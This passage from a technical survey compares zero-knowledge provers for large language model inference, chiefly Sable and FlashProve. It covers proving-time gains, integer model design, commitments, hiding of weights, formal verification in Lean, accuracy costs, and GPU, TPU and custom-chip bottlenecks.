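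Proving time per parameter also depends on model size. zkLLM's two rows come from the same prover, GPU and number of tokens, yet the smaller model takes almost ten times as long per parameter. Across the OPT models, a 104-fold increase in parameters raises zkLLM's proving time only from 73.9 to 713 seconds. Sun and colleagues attribute this to larger tensors using the GPU's parallel hardware better, and to intermediate computations growing more slowly than the parameter count. Comparing a GPT-2 prover with a prover for a 30-billion-parameter model would therefore exaggerate the progress between them.

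By a crude comparison with the 90-hour figure, the time to prove one word of output has fallen about 3,500-fold. Sable took 92.5 seconds to prove a 4,096-token sequence, which includes at least one new word, on a model about 22 times as large. An unknown part of the speedup comes from different hardware and prompt lengths.

### How much of the gain is hardware?

Part of Sable's 40- to 64-fold gain over zkLLM comes from its GPU. The card has 3.5 times as many cores as the A100, and its clock is roughly 1.8 times as fast by the published specifications. A program limited only by arithmetic speed could therefore run about six times faster on the newer card.

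Memory speed also limits real provers, and it has improved less. Solberg estimated how long each part of the proving work should take on different GPUs, and the total was about the same for the RTX PRO 6000 as for an H100. An H100 has about twice the memory bandwidth of the A100 that zkLLM used, and somewhat less than twice its integer speed. These comparisons put the hardware gain at only about a factor of two.

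If better hardware accounts for a factor of two to six, everything else accounts for a factor of roughly 7 to 32. A threefold hardware gain seems a reasonable middle value, and would leave a factor of 13 to 21 for better protocols and programming. Hardware would then explain a little under 30% of the improvement on a log scale.

FlashProve provides a check on this estimate. Its figure of 0.56 picoseconds, measured on an H100, is 54 times lower than zkLLM's. If the hardware accounts for a factor of two, a factor of 27 remains. Dropping zero-knowledge cannot explain this gain, because FlashProve hides the weights just as zkLLM does. FlashProve's short context does explain part of it.

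Rerunning old code on another card also shows how much timings depend on the machine. *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* reports that zkLLM's public code took 388 seconds with Llama-2-7B on an RTX 3090, a gaming card, compared with the original 620 seconds on an A100. The paper doesn't state the prompt length. Xia and colleagues found that the code doesn't support prompts shorter than 1,024 tokens, and that doubling the prompt from 1,024 to 2,048 tokens raises the proving time by 42%. If the rerun used 1,024 tokens, a 2,048-token prompt would have taken about 551 seconds. The gaming card was therefore between 1.1 and 1.6 times as fast as the A100, depending on the rerun's prompt length, with no change in the cryptography.

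A newer prover, run on the same type of GPU as zkLLM, shows a far smaller gain than Sable does. *zkLLMPoT* (2026) reports 130.6 seconds for a 13-billion-parameter model over 512 tokens, and Xia and colleagues list the GPU as a 40 GB A100. This is 19.6 picoseconds per parameter and token, about a third below zkLLM's figure from two years earlier. The comparison is rough. The proof covers only some of the model's operations, which lowers the figure, but the short input spreads the fixed work over fewer tokens, which raises it.

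Some of zkLLM's proving time probably went to overhead rather than cryptographic work. Its released program starts a separate process for each stage of the proof and sets up the GPU again each time. One improvement that Xia and colleagues tested was keeping the prover running between stages.

Their timings also make the starting point of the comparison less certain. They report 47.8 seconds of proving for Llama-2-7B at 2,048 tokens on an A100, about a thirteenth of the published 620 seconds. They collected these timings to see how proving time divides among stages, and advise against comparing absolute times between provers. If 47.8 seconds covered the whole proof, zkLLM's figure would be about 3.3 picoseconds and Sable's gain only four- to sevenfold, most of which the newer GPU could explain. The RTX 3090 result is much closer to the published time, so the 47.8 seconds more likely leaves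 out part of the work or the time spent starting each stage. Until someone runs zkLLM and a late-2026 prover on the same GPU with the same model, the estimated 13- to 21-fold gain from better protocols and programming remains rough.

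## How do the fastest provers of 2026 work?

Sable and FlashProve both came out in November 2026 and follow the same basic plan. Each replaces the language model with an integer version, commits to the values that arise when the model runs, and uses random checks over a finite field to show that those values are consistent. The main difference is that Tomer Solberg of MoonMath.ai built Sable for models whose weights are public, so its proofs can reveal data that FlashProve's have to hide.

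### An exact integer model

Sable's integer model has no floating-point step. Solberg stores the residual stream, the row of numbers that each layer reads and updates for every token, as 24-bit integers. Before a matrix product, the model divides each row by the smallest power of two that brings every entry between −127 and 127, then rounds the results to 8-bit integers. For the row (300, −1000, 40), dividing by 4 would leave −250, which is out of range, so the model divides by 8 and gets (38, −125, 5).

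The proof has to show that the divisor is the smallest that works. Otherwise a prover could divide by 16 and get (19, −62, 3), which is a slightly different computation. A dishonest provider could then try many such variants until it found a reply it preferred. To rule this out, Sable's prover also points to one entry, here −1000, that would not have fit with the next smaller divisor.

Each column of weights has its own fixed power-of-two scale. In a matrix product, the row and column scales stay outside the sum, so the sum is an exact integer, and a single shift at the end applies both scales. Tables supply the values of functions such as the exponential. Each entry is the integer nearest to the true value, so different machines build the same table.

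A program converts an ordinary set of weights to this form in under four minutes on one GPU. It first applies a fixed random rotation to the residual stream, which spreads unusually large values over many entries without changing what the original model computes. Without the rotation, one very large entry would force a large divisor on its whole row, and the small entries would round to zero. The program then runs the model on 1,024 tokens of technical English to choose the fixed scales. If a later input produces a value outside the range these scales allow, the integer model's output is undefined and an honest prover has to abort. Anyone with the weights can rerun the model to confirm that the abort was genuine.

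### Bounds that stop values wrapping

Proving a rounded division in a small field takes two checks. Suppose the model divides 37 by 4 and rounds the result to 9. The prover first shows that the remainder 37 + 2 − 4 · 9 = 3 is in the range from 0 to 3. Among ordinary integers, only the correct quotient gives a remainder in that range. But modulo 101, the false quotient 35 also passes, because 37 + 2 − 4 · 35 = −101, which is 0 modulo 101. The prover therefore also shows that the quotient is at most 24, which rules out the false answers because four times the quotient then stays below 101.

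Sable adds such bounds wherever a relation could wrap around the prime, and checks them by looking values up in one table of 2²⁶ rows, about 67 million. Solberg proves on paper that, with these bounds, each relation holds modulo the prime exactly when it holds for ordinary integers.

Such bounds are easy to overlook. In the step that normalizes a row, omitting one bound would let a false scale pass when the sum of squares is 130,050, because 130,050 · 2¹⁴ exceeds Sable's prime by only 32,767. During development, a randomized search found forgeries in another rounding step that lacked a bound. Solberg added the bound and a test to check that the verifier rejects the forged rows.

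A bound on a lookup table's inputs can also replace a comparison. For softmax, the model subtracts each attention score from the largest score in its row, then looks up the exponential of the negated difference. The prover names the position with the largest score. If it names the wrong position, at least one difference will be negative, and that lookup will fail because the table has no rows for negative inputs.

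Sable splits its lookups into batches of at most 2³⁰ to keep false table entries from canceling out. A 4,096-token proof has 103 batches, and a 16,384-token proof has 726. Each batch has its own record of how often it used each table row, but one check over the table covers all the batches.

### Codes and hash trees

Sable arranges the committed values in columns of up to 2²³ (about 8.4 million) numbers. The prover treats the numbers in a column as the coefficients of a polynomial and evaluates it at twice as many points, which encodes the column with a Reed–Solomon code. Two different polynomials of this size agree at fewer than half of the points, so changing even one number in a column changes more than half of the encoded values. The prover hashes the encoded values in small groups, then hashes those hashes in pairs, and continues until only 128 hashes are left, which form the commitment.

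At the end, the verifier's randomness selects 153 positions, and the prover reveals every column's encoded values at those positions. The verifier checks these values against the hashes and the claims from the sumchecks. In Solberg's analysis, a false claim survives the check at one position with probability about 0.72, and at all 153 with probability about 2⁻⁷³. The extra computing that a forger must do for each attempt accounts for the rest of the 103 bits of security.

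This design explains why the proofs are so large. A 4,096-token proof has about 32,600 columns, and each position reveals four encoded values per column. These values take up roughly 76 of the proof's 134.8 MiB. Solberg therefore packs the data into a small number of long columns, even where this means committing to some padding.

Sable mixes columns of different lengths and commits to only every second stage of the final check. Solberg knows of no published theorem that covers exactly this combination, and instead uses several known results together to cover it. The estimated error from this part is around 2⁻¹⁵⁹, so a slightly weaker bound would make no practical difference, though an outright mistake in the argument could.

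### One layer at a time

The full witness for 16,384 tokens takes up several terabytes, so Sable never stores it. In the first pass, the prover runs the model forward. For each layer, it computes the witness, commits to it and counts its lookups, then discards everything except the residual stream that enters the next layer. The saved residual stream data comes to about 27 GB across all 64 layers, and the prover keeps it in the host computer's memory.

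The prover gets the random numbers for the lookup check only after committing to every layer, because a dishonest prover that knew them earlier could choose false values that pass it. The second pass runs backward from the reply to the input tokens. It recomputes each layer's witness from the saved rows and reduces claims about the layer's output to claims about its input. Recomputing a layer takes about 42 milliseconds at 4,096 tokens, while proving it takes about a second. Once the prover has the 153 positions, it recomputes each layer a third time to read the values there.

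The model's 8-bit weights, about 33 GiB, also stay in host memory, and the prover copies them to the GPU layer by layer. The GPU therefore needs room for only one layer's work, however many layers the model has. Peak GPU memory is 37 GiB for 4,096 tokens and 72 GiB for 16,384. With longer sequences, even a single layer's witness can be too large for the GPU. In Solberg's tests, the prover ran out of memory on a 96 GB GPU with a sequence of about 32,000 tokens.

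### Streaming 400 billion parameters

FlashProve applies the same idea to a model about twelve times as large. Anthropic's Frontier Red Team built it with collaborators at MIT, the Swiss university EPFL and the company StarkWare. It starts from a public 4-bit version of Llama 4 Maverick and, like Sable, turns it into an integer function that uses tables for steps such as softmax. According to Solberg, it also commits with Reed–Solomon codes and hash trees, but works in a 64-bit field. Sums can grow much larger in that field before they wrap around, but each number takes twice as much memory. Razzaq reports that Anthropic believes the hash-based design also protects against quantum computers.

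At 4 bits each, 400 billion weights take about 200 GB, more than the GPU's 80 GB. As Pogorelec describes, FlashProve streams them through the GPU in layer-sized segments. The prover can use each loaded segment for every request in a batch.

Batching greatly reduces FlashProve's proving time per request. *Maverick* (2026), a paper that happens to share the model's name and describes another way to check inference, reports that FlashProve takes 58.8 seconds to prove a single request of 1,024 tokens and about 223 seconds to prove a batch of 24. If the time consists of a fixed part plus an equal amount for each request, the fixed part is about 52 seconds and each request adds about 7. A batch of 64 would then take 509 seconds, fairly close to the 531 implied by the published speed for that size. Most of the time for a single request would therefore go to work that the prover does once per batch,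 probably including loading the weights and opening their commitment.

Razzaq attributes part of FlashProve's speed to its work growing with the 17 billion active parameters instead of all 400 billion. That is probably true of the 7 seconds per request. The fixed part of the proving time is harder to shrink, because a batch of 24,576 tokens is likely to use nearly every expert at least once.

Before FlashProve, only one system had proved Llama 4 Maverick. It took 14.3 hours per 1,000 tokens, according to *Anthropic's FlashProve can prove which AI model really answered you* (Constantin, 2026). FlashProve is more than 5,000 times faster in batches of 24 and about 900 times faster on single requests, though these comparisons aren't adjusted for differences in hardware.

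### Hiding the weights and the choice of experts

In a mixture-of-experts model, a small component called the router picks the experts that process each token. The router's choices depend on the weights as well as the prompt, so publishing its choices would reveal something about a secret model. A zero-knowledge proof has to show that the right experts processed each token without revealing which ones they were.

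In Qwen3-30B-A3B, each token uses 8 of the 128 experts in a layer. To prove that the right experts were chosen, Sable's prover commits to one bit per expert and proves that exactly eight of the bits are 1. It also proves that every selected expert has a router score at or above a threshold and that every other expert has a score at or below it, with a fixed rule for ties.

The prover then uses the committed choice to select the right weights by multiplication. Suppose four experts' weights have the values 5, 8, 2 and 9 at the point where a sumcheck uses them, and a token uses the third expert. The prover multiplies the values by 0, 0, 1 and 0 and adds the results, which gives 2. The verifier checks a claim about this sum over all four experts, and the claim has the same form whichever expert the token used.

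Sable's openings still leak information about these committed values. To prevent this, a prover has to mix random numbers into the commitments and the sumcheck messages, so that the verifier learns nothing from what it sees. Solberg has not built a version that does this. FlashProve's proofs are zero-knowledge, so they have to hide the router's choices along with the weights, possibly by masking a construction like this one.

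Solberg reports that one FlashProve weight commitment can serve at most 688,127 batches while keeping the weights hidden. At 24 requests per batch, that is 16.5 million requests, which agrees with the published figure of roughly 16 million. The limit presumably exists because each batch reveals a few positions of the encoded weights, and the random numbers mixed into them can hide only a limited number of positions. A provider that proved every request separately would need a new commitment, which takes 39 minutes, after 688,127 requests. Song's FlashProve-Next avoids this limit by opening the weight columns inside a zero-knowledge proof, so the verifier never sees the encoded values.

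### What Lean covers

Anthropic's language model Claude helped build FlashProve. Constantin reports that Claude's choices can be hard to audit, so the team proved the main security guarantees in Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step of a proof. They proved that the protocol is sound, zero-knowledge and complete (an honest prover can convince the verifier).

The team also wrote a verifier in Lean and proved that it accepts only statements covered by the soundness theorem. This verifier is slow, so the release includes a faster one in C++ for everyday use. The two agreed on every test proof, but this is weaker evidence than a formal proof that the C++ verifier is correct, because a bug might appear only on an input designed to exploit it.

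The prover has not been formally verified, and a bug in it could leak weights through proofs that pass verification. Zero-knowledge, which keeps the weights secret, depends on the prover drawing fresh random numbers and using them exactly as the protocol requires. A bug would not threaten soundness, because a faulty prover cannot make a correct verifier accept a false statement.

The Lean proofs also concern a mathematical description of the protocol. Pogorelec notes that Anthropic does not promise that the paper, the Lean protocol and the running code all match. Somebody has to read the Lean statements and confirm that they express the intended guarantees, and the release includes an interactive visualizer for this purpose. Sable has no machine-checked proof and relies on written proofs and on tests with deliberate forgeries.

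### Results

The table gives single-GPU results. Sable ran on an RTX PRO 6000 and FlashProve on an H100. FlashProve's proof size and verification time are for each of the 24 requests.

| System and model | Tokens | Proving time | Peak GPU memory | Proof size | Checking on one CPU core or thread |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sable, Qwen2.5-32B | 4,096 | 92.5 s | 37 GiB | 135 MiB | 19 s |
| Sable, Qwen2.5-32B | 16,384 | 397.5 s | 72 GiB | 346 MiB | 40 s |
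| Sable, Qwen3-32B | 4,096 | 121.8 s | 37 GiB | 165 MiB | 27 s |
| Sable, Qwen3-32B | 16,384 | 668.7 s | 82 GiB | 477 MiB | 56 s |
| Sable, Qwen3-30B-A3B | 4,096 | 84.7 s | 18 GiB | 106 MiB | 20 s |
| Sable, Qwen3-30B-A3B | 16,384 | 265.7 s | 68 GiB | 220 MiB | 30 s |
| FlashProve, Llama 4 Maverick | 24 of 1,024 | 223 s | fits in 80 GB | 18.8 MB | 21 s |

Solberg's prompts were random tokens, and each run added 16 generated tokens. Proving time does not depend on the content, because the prover checks every value, whatever it is. A prompt of real text took 92.3 seconds at 4,096 tokens, and so did a run that sampled tokens at random instead of always taking the most likely one.

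Qwen3-32B takes longer to prove than Qwen2.5-32B, although they are about the same size. It has 64 query heads per layer instead of 40, so there are more attention scores to prove, and it also normalizes the queries and keys. Sable also could not use one of its speedups for Qwen3-32B's 16,384-token proof, because the speedup did not fit in GPU memory.

FlashProve is the better prover for mixture-of-experts models. Solberg finds that it takes 6 to 11 times less time per active parameter and token than Sable does on Qwen3-30B-A3B. FlashProve does this while hiding the weights, though with shorter contexts.

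### What each proof establishes

A valid Sable proof shows that the entire reply is exactly what the committed integer model produces from the prompt. If the model always takes the most likely token, the prover shows for each generated token that no other token in the 152,064-token vocabulary has a higher score. If the model samples tokens at random, the random numbers come from a hash of the client's own random number, the prompt, the settings and the weight commitment. The provider therefore cannot generate several replies and prove whichever it likes best. It could still refuse to answer until a client's random number led to a reply it liked, so Solberg suggests that clients count refusals.

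To check a Sable proof, the client has to see the whole input. If the provider adds a hidden system prompt, the proof covers a different sequence of tokens and the client's verifier rejects it. Sable therefore doesn't suit services that keep their system prompts secret. The verifier also needs every prompt and reply in a batch, so a provider cannot batch requests from different customers without showing them each other's text.

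FlashProve does not check random sampling or detect when the provider has cut a reply short. Its default proof covers only the model's first choice for one token after a 1,024-token window, so a 300-token reply would need 300 proofs. Generating them would take about 46 minutes on one H100, and the customer would have to download 5.6 GB and spend almost an hour and a half checking them. Sable can cover a reply of the same length, with a prompt of nearly 3,800 tokens, in a single 92.5-second proof, but for a much smaller model and without hiding the weights.

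Checking only a few tokens can expose a provider that swaps in a cheaper model. If the cheaper model picks the same token as the advertised one 80% of the time, each check has a 20% chance of exposing the swap, and 20 checks raise the chance to about 99%. The customer must choose the tokens after seeing the reply, and the method works well only if an honest provider passes nearly every check.

### The price in accuracy

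Song objects that an honest provider serving the original model can fail a check. Solberg reports that FlashProve's integer model and the 16-bit original disagree on the most likely token at 6.8% of positions in one set of texts and 9.4% in another. At the lower rate, if the differences were independent, fewer than one in a thousand 100-token replies from the original model would match the integer model at every position. This may be why FlashProve's optional policy for checking whole replies uses a looser test.

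Sable's integer version of Qwen2.5-32B differs from the original at 13.7% of positions. The provider serves the integer model, so these differences affect the quality of the replies but do not cause proofs to fail. Sable's rate is not directly comparable to FlashProve's because they come from different models. FlashProve's rate also presumably includes the loss from rounding the weights to 4 bits before converting them to integers.

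Sable's 8.3% increase in perplexity is also for Qwen2.5-32B, and part of it comes from the 8-bit queries and keys. For the two Qwen3 models, Solberg found a partial remedy that adds nothing to the proof. An attention score is a sum of products of query and key values, and the integer model fixes their combined scale but not how that scale is divided between them. With the original division, the keys in most Qwen3 layers used only about 2 of their 8 bits. Choosing the division separately for each group of attention heads removed 53% of the perplexity gap for Qwen3-30B-A3B and 23% for Qwen3-32B.

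With this change, both Qwen3 models score within 1.6 percentage points of the originals on MMLU, a set of multiple-choice questions on many subjects, and within 1.7 points on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. Users who mainly want answers to such questions would probably notice little difference. These results don't show how much the 8.3% increase in perplexity affects Qwen2.5-32B. FlashProve's developers ran no task benchmarks, so it isn't clear how much its 6.8% to 9.4% of differing tokens would lower test scores.

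## Where does proving time go, and how much can hardware help?

Sable and FlashProve each prove a large model on one GPU. Like other provers, they spend most of their time on a few operations, called kernels, that they repeat on very large arrays of numbers. Faster hardware reduces proving time only as far as it speeds up the kernels that take the most time, and these differ between provers.

### The kernels

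In sumcheck, the prover goes through a table of numbers in pairs. It draws a straight line through each pair and evaluates the line at a few points to build the polynomial it sends (Narang, Daftardar and Reagen, *zkDuel*, 2026). Once it has the random challenge, it replaces each pair with the line's value at that challenge, which halves the table. In the earlier matrix example, the challenge was 2, so the pair 5 and 10 became 5 + 2 · (10 − 5) = 15.

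Lookup arguments such as LogUp add up fractions, and division in a finite field is slow. A prover can save time by grouping divisions. To find 1/a and 1/b, it inverts the product ab once, then multiplies the result by b and by a. On a GPU, the threads that share a product have to wait for one another.

Elliptic-curve commitments use multi-scalar multiplication (MSM), a sum of curve points, each multiplied by a large number. Provers group points with equal multipliers into buckets, so 3P + 5Q + 3R becomes 3(P + R) + 5Q. Each addition of two points still takes several multiplications of very large numbers.

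The number-theoretic transform (NTT) turns a polynomial's coefficients into its values at many points. For example, a prover might evaluate 1 + 2x + 3x² + 4x³ modulo 5 at x = 1 and x = 4. Both points square to 1, so the even-power terms add up to 4 at both. The odd-power terms add up to 1 at x = 1 and −1 at x = 4, so the two values are 4 + 1 = 0 and 4 − 1 = 3. The prover calculates each sum only once. For N coefficients and N points, repeating this split reduces the work from about N² multiplications to about N log N, but the program has to combine numbers that are far apart in memory.

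Hash-based commitments add two more kernels, encoding and hashing. Sable encodes with NTTs.

Xia and colleagues timed these six kernels and plain field multiplication on an A100. They compared each kernel's performance with the highest speeds they measured on the card for copying data and issuing integer instructions.

| Kernel | Main limit on the A100 | Share of the card's measured maximum |
|---|---|---|
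| MSM | arithmetic, with each large-number operation waiting for the last | 15–23% of copying speed |
| NTT | scattered memory access | 26–39% of copying speed, 9–17% of integer speed |
| Sumcheck (degree 2) | integer instructions | 100–111% of one integer pipeline, 31–59% of copying speed |
| Lookup | threads waiting for one another, integer instructions | 77–78% of integer speed, at most 5% of copying speed |
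| Hashing | instruction rate | 63% of both integer pipelines (Poseidon2), 12% of copying speed (BLAKE3) |
| Reed–Solomon encoding | memory bandwidth | 74–76% of copying speed |
| Field multiplication | memory bandwidth | 88–100% of copying speed |

On the A100, sumcheck reached the limit of the integer circuits before that of memory bandwidth, which earlier papers treat as the limit, so faster memory alone would not have helped. Xia and colleagues also disagree with *ZKProphet* (Verma, Yuan and colleagues, 2025), which attributes slow NTTs to the GPU's 32-bit integer circuits. The NTT used at most 17% of the A100's integer speed. On the same card, the NTT inside the Reed–Solomon encoder ran about twice as close to copying speed, which suggests that the arrangement of data in memory matters more than integer speed.

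Number size also affects how much low-level GPU code helps. Narang and colleagues wrote the same sumcheck kernels in CUDA, Nvidia's low-level language, and in Triton, a more convenient language based on Python. On an H100, CUDA was typically 3.5 times as fast for 32-bit numbers but only 1.4 times as fast for 256-bit numbers. Fixed overheads, such as the time to start each kernel, take up a larger share of the running time when the arithmetic is quick. Recent provers use small fields, so careful programming matters more for them.

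### Time shares in six provers

Xia and colleagues also timed six complete provers. They ran three on A100 GPUs and three on CPUs, usually took the median of three runs, and sorted the time into categories such as witness generation, sumcheck and openings. The provers use different fields and security levels, so only each category's share of the total time can be compared across them.

| Prover | What it proved | Largest shares of proving time |
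|---|---|---|
| zkLLM, 1,024 tokens | one layer of Llama-2-7B | openings 36%, witness 32% |
| zkLLM, 2,048 tokens | one layer of Llama-2-7B | witness 44%, openings 26% |
| VeriLoRA, 64 tokens | a fine-tuning step, 7B model | openings 47% |
| DeepProve | Gemma 3 270M | sumcheck and lookups together 45–63%, commitment 18–25% |
| Expander | one transformer block | sumcheck 80–85% |
| ZKTorch | one perceptron block | commitment 56% |

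The sixth prover, VeriDP, proves private training of small networks and spends almost no time on commitments. No single kernel dominates in all six provers, so a chip that greatly speeds up Expander might do little for ZKTorch.

The zkLLM times are for one of the model's 32 layers. One layer took 47.8 seconds at 2,048 tokens, so the whole model would take about 25 minutes. This resolves the earlier doubt about zkLLM's published speed, and the 47.8 seconds is not evidence that Sable's gain over zkLLM is only four- to sevenfold.

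When the prompt doubled, witness generation rose from about 11 to 21 seconds per layer, while openings stayed at about 12 seconds. These times are the shares multiplied by the total times. The attention scores are part of the witness, and their number quadruples when the prompt doubles. The weights don't change, so opening them takes the same time for any prompt.

VeriLoRA shows this more clearly, because Xia and colleagues timed its weight openings separately. For the 7-billion-parameter model, these openings took about 11.5 seconds at every length from 64 to 2,048 tokens, varying by less than 1%. They made up 30% of proving time at 64 tokens but under 5% at 2,048, while openings of intermediate values grew from 6.2 to 54.6 seconds. Provers can therefore save time by merging the weight openings of short requests, as FlashProve's batches probably do.

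Building the witness doesn't have to remain a large share of proving time. Sable builds each layer's witness three times, but this takes only about 9% of its proving time at 4,096 tokens.

### Amdahl's law

If a kernel takes a share s of the time and becomes k times as fast, the new proving time is

(1 − s) + s/k

of the old one. This is Amdahl's law. zkLLM's openings take 36% of the time at 1,024 tokens, so making them ten times as fast gives 0.64 + 0.036 = 0.676. The proof becomes about a third shorter, from 33.6 to 22.7 seconds per layer. Even if openings took no time at all, the other work would still take 21.5 seconds. At 2,048 tokens, the same tenfold speedup would shorten the proof by only 23%.

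Real accelerators show the same effect. *Chimera* (Farheen and Tsoutsos, 2026) moves sumcheck to a GPU and keeps its data there between rounds. Xia and colleagues list a speedup of 7.96 times for sumcheck but only 1.27 to 1.64 times for the whole proof, because the polynomial commitment became the next bottleneck. If the 7.96 applies to every case, Amdahl's law implies that sumcheck originally took between 24% and 45% of the proving time.

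Faster arithmetic in Sable similarly had little effect on the total GPU time for a layer. Solberg found a faster way to multiply elements of the large field, which raised the rate by 45%, from 255 to 371 billion multiplications per second. This shortened the sumcheck for the feed-forward part of a layer by 10% and reduced GPU time for the whole layer by 3%.

### What better programming removes

Xia and colleagues tried to speed up zkLLM by changing only its code. Proving one layer at 1,024 tokens took 29.1 seconds before the changes and 29.0 after. Keeping the prover running between stages saved 2.3 seconds, and keeping intermediate data on the GPU instead of the disk saved 1.3. But sorting points into buckets for the MSMs added 1.3 seconds, because the setup took longer than the smaller sums saved. A new way of generating the witness added 2.2 seconds on this server, although it had saved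 4.8 on their other server.

These timings also come from a version of the code with a serious flaw. It doesn't tie the values of the weights to the claim, so a proof with altered weights still passes. A corrected version might take longer.

Programming can achieve much more than this result, as Solberg showed with Sable. The GPU originally had to stop, send data and wait several thousand times per layer, because the CPU did the hashing that produces each sumcheck challenge. Solberg moved the hashing to the GPU and removed other similar pauses, which cut the time for an eight-layer test proof from about 23 to 16 seconds.

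The CPU still had to start every GPU operation. The middle layers of a model need the same operations on different data, so Sable now records the operations for one of these layers and replays them for the others. Together, removing pauses and replaying operations cut the time for the full 4,096-token proof from 134 to 101 seconds. Later changes to shrink the proof and tighten its security raised the time to 108 seconds, and further optimizations brought it down to about 92.

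The table gives full-proof times in seconds, each before and after one change.

| Change to Sable | 4,096 tokens | 16,384 tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Replay recorded GPU work | 133 → 106 | 503 → 497 |
| Combine openings layer by layer, avoiding two rebuilds of the witness | 108.2 → 99.3 | 479.1 → 419.3 |
| Prepare claims on the GPU | 99.3 → 97.0 | 419.3 → 411.3 |
| Replace some multiplications with additions | 97.0 → 96.6 | 411.3 → 410.9 |
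| Simplify the hashing for challenges | 96.6 → 93.1 | 410.9 → 404.9 |
| Write the next stage's data directly from the lookup kernel | 93.1 → 92.4 | 404.9 → 397.1 |

Replay saved 20% on the shorter sequence but only 1% on the longer one, where the GPU was already busy almost all the time. Avoiding witness rebuilds helped more on the longer sequence. Replacing multiplications with additions hardly helped at either length, because multiplications are already quick in Sable's small field. But Narang and colleagues found that a similar change made their 256-bit kernels 1.55 to 1.75 times as fast.

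Some attempts to speed up Sable made it slower. A compiler tool cut the time to generate one layer's witness from 42.6 to 34.2 milliseconds, but the proofs as a whole took longer and needed 9.5 GiB more memory.

Solberg's cost model estimates proving time from the number of operations and the GPU's published speeds. It gives 38 seconds for the 4,096-token proof, which took 92.5 seconds when measured, and 254 seconds for the 16,384-token proof, which took 397.5. Better code for the same method on the same GPU might therefore make proving 1.6 to 2.5 times faster, but this range is rough because the model is only accurate to about a factor of two.

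### GPUs and AI chips

GPU libraries such as ICICLE and sppark provide ready-made versions of common kernels. Solberg compared Sable with a library built on sppark, using the same GPU. The library took 10.2 milliseconds to encode 26 columns, while Sable took 6.1. The library was faster at a simple sumcheck, taking 1.17 milliseconds to Sable's 1.50, but only Sable's time included hashing for the challenges. None of the libraries Solberg tested would have made the whole prover faster.

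Hardware lowers the overhead factor only if it speeds up proving more than it speeds up inference. Tensor cores could do this, because inference already relies on them and most provers hardly use them.

*TensorZKP* (Lu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) rewrites field arithmetic, sumcheck and encoding as low-precision matrix products that tensor cores can compute, while the GPU's ordinary cores handle the reductions modulo the prime. The system proves a circuit with 2²⁵ (about 34 million) multiplications in 0.215 seconds and is 36 times as fast as earlier GPU provers. That time was measured for a complete proof, but the circuit was a generic one, not a language model.

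Sable would probably gain much less from tensor cores. TensorZKP takes 4.04 milliseconds for a simple sumcheck over 2²⁵ terms. Sable takes 1.50 milliseconds for one over 2²⁴ terms using ordinary cores, so it is already slightly faster per term, though the two may differ in field size and GPU. Sumcheck rounds also take only about a third of Sable's proving time at 4,096 tokens, so making them ten times as fast would reduce proving time by roughly 30%.

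Google's TPUs are AI chips with even larger matrix units. *Enabling AI ASICs for Zero Knowledge Proof* (Tong, Huang and colleagues, 2026) reports that the best GPU methods for MSMs and NTTs ran about 30 times slower when moved directly to a TPU. One reason is that TPUs work on large blocks of neighboring data and are slow at rearranging individual numbers. Another is that multiplying very large numbers produces long chains of carries.

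The method avoids the carries by storing a large number as its remainders modulo several small ones. With the moduli 7, 11 and 13, for example, 23 becomes (2, 1, 10) and 31 becomes (3, 9, 5). Multiplying each pair of remainders and reducing by its modulus gives (6, 9, 11), which represents 713, the correct product. The reduction modulo the proof system's prime then becomes an 8-bit matrix product.

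With this method, eight TPU v6e chips computed NTTs on 753-bit numbers up to ten times as fast as a V100, an Nvidia GPU from 2017. They would compare less favorably with a current GPU. For MSMs, their estimated speed is about the same as the V100's for 753-bit numbers and lower for 256-bit ones.

Small-field provers have few carries to avoid, so this method would help them less. Another TPU method has beaten GPUs at NTTs on numbers below 32 bits, but only for transforms of up to 2¹⁷ points, while Sable's encoded columns have up to 2²⁴.

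### Reconfigurable and custom chips

A field-programmable gate array (FPGA) is a chip whose circuits the user can reconfigure. Most FPGA work on proofs has focused on MSMs, which neither Sable nor FlashProve uses for its commitments. A design by Hirner and colleagues is more relevant because it speeds up a hash-based commitment. They found that random memory accesses slowed the encoding most, and reorganized the work to avoid random writes. Xia and colleagues list speedups of up to 264 times for committing and 65 times for proving over CPU software. In a complete proof system, the speedup was 3.85 times.

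The CPU software was the scheme mentioned earlier that takes 463 seconds for 2²⁸ values, so a 65-fold speedup would cut that to about 7 seconds. Sable's GPU proof of 4,096 tokens takes 0.3 seconds per 2²⁸ committed witness values, including all its other work. The two systems use different codes and prove different things, but the comparison gives little reason to expect an FPGA to beat a GPU here.

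ASICs, chips built for a single purpose, have the largest published speedups. *Need for zkSpeed* (2025) proposes a 366 mm² chip for proofs based on sumcheck and MSMs. NoCap targets hash-based proofs, zkPHIRE handles more complex constraints than zkSpeed, and PipeSC speeds up sumcheck alone. The figures for NoCap, zkSpeed and zkPHIRE come from simulated designs, not manufactured chips. The table compares the results for these designs with those measured on existing AI hardware.

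| Work | Hardware | Reported speedup | Compared with | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TensorZKP | GPU tensor cores | 36× | earlier GPU provers | measured, full proof |
| Tong and colleagues | eight TPU v6e chips | up to 10× | V100 GPU | measured, NTT only |
| NoCap | custom chip | 586× | 32-core CPU | simulated, full proof |
| zkSpeed | custom chip | 801× | CPU | simulated, full proof |
| zkPHIRE | custom chip | 1,486× | CPU | simulated |
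| PipeSC | custom chip | up to 2,756× | CPU library | proposed design, sumcheck only |
| PipeSC | custom chip | 5× | GPU prover | proposed design, sumcheck only |

PipeSC's speedup depends heavily on the baseline. Its two rows show that it is thousands of times faster than a CPU library but only five times faster than a GPU prover. CPU baselines can also be weak. *MamaBearZKP* (Zhang, Guo and colleagues, 2026) argues that existing provers leave much of a CPU's performance unused.

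Memory bandwidth limits how much a custom chip can speed up proving. zkSpeed is designed for 2 TB/s, only about 1.5 times the copying speed that Xia and colleagues measured on an A100. Some of Sable's largest lookup steps already use 83% to 88% of its GPU's memory bandwidth. A custom chip with similar bandwidth could speed up those steps substantially only by keeping more data on the chip or moving less of it.

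It is also unclear how these designs would perform on language models. Xia and colleagues reviewed twenty accelerators, including GPU systems, and found that only three had been tested on a machine-learning workload, each time a convolutional network, and one of those three results was a simulation. Nine accelerators mainly speed up MSMs or NTTs, only one speeds up witness generation, and none focuses on lookups for functions such as softmax. The largest test circuits had about a billion constraints, whereas a 2,048-token pass through a 7-billion-parameter model takes around 10¹³ multiplications.

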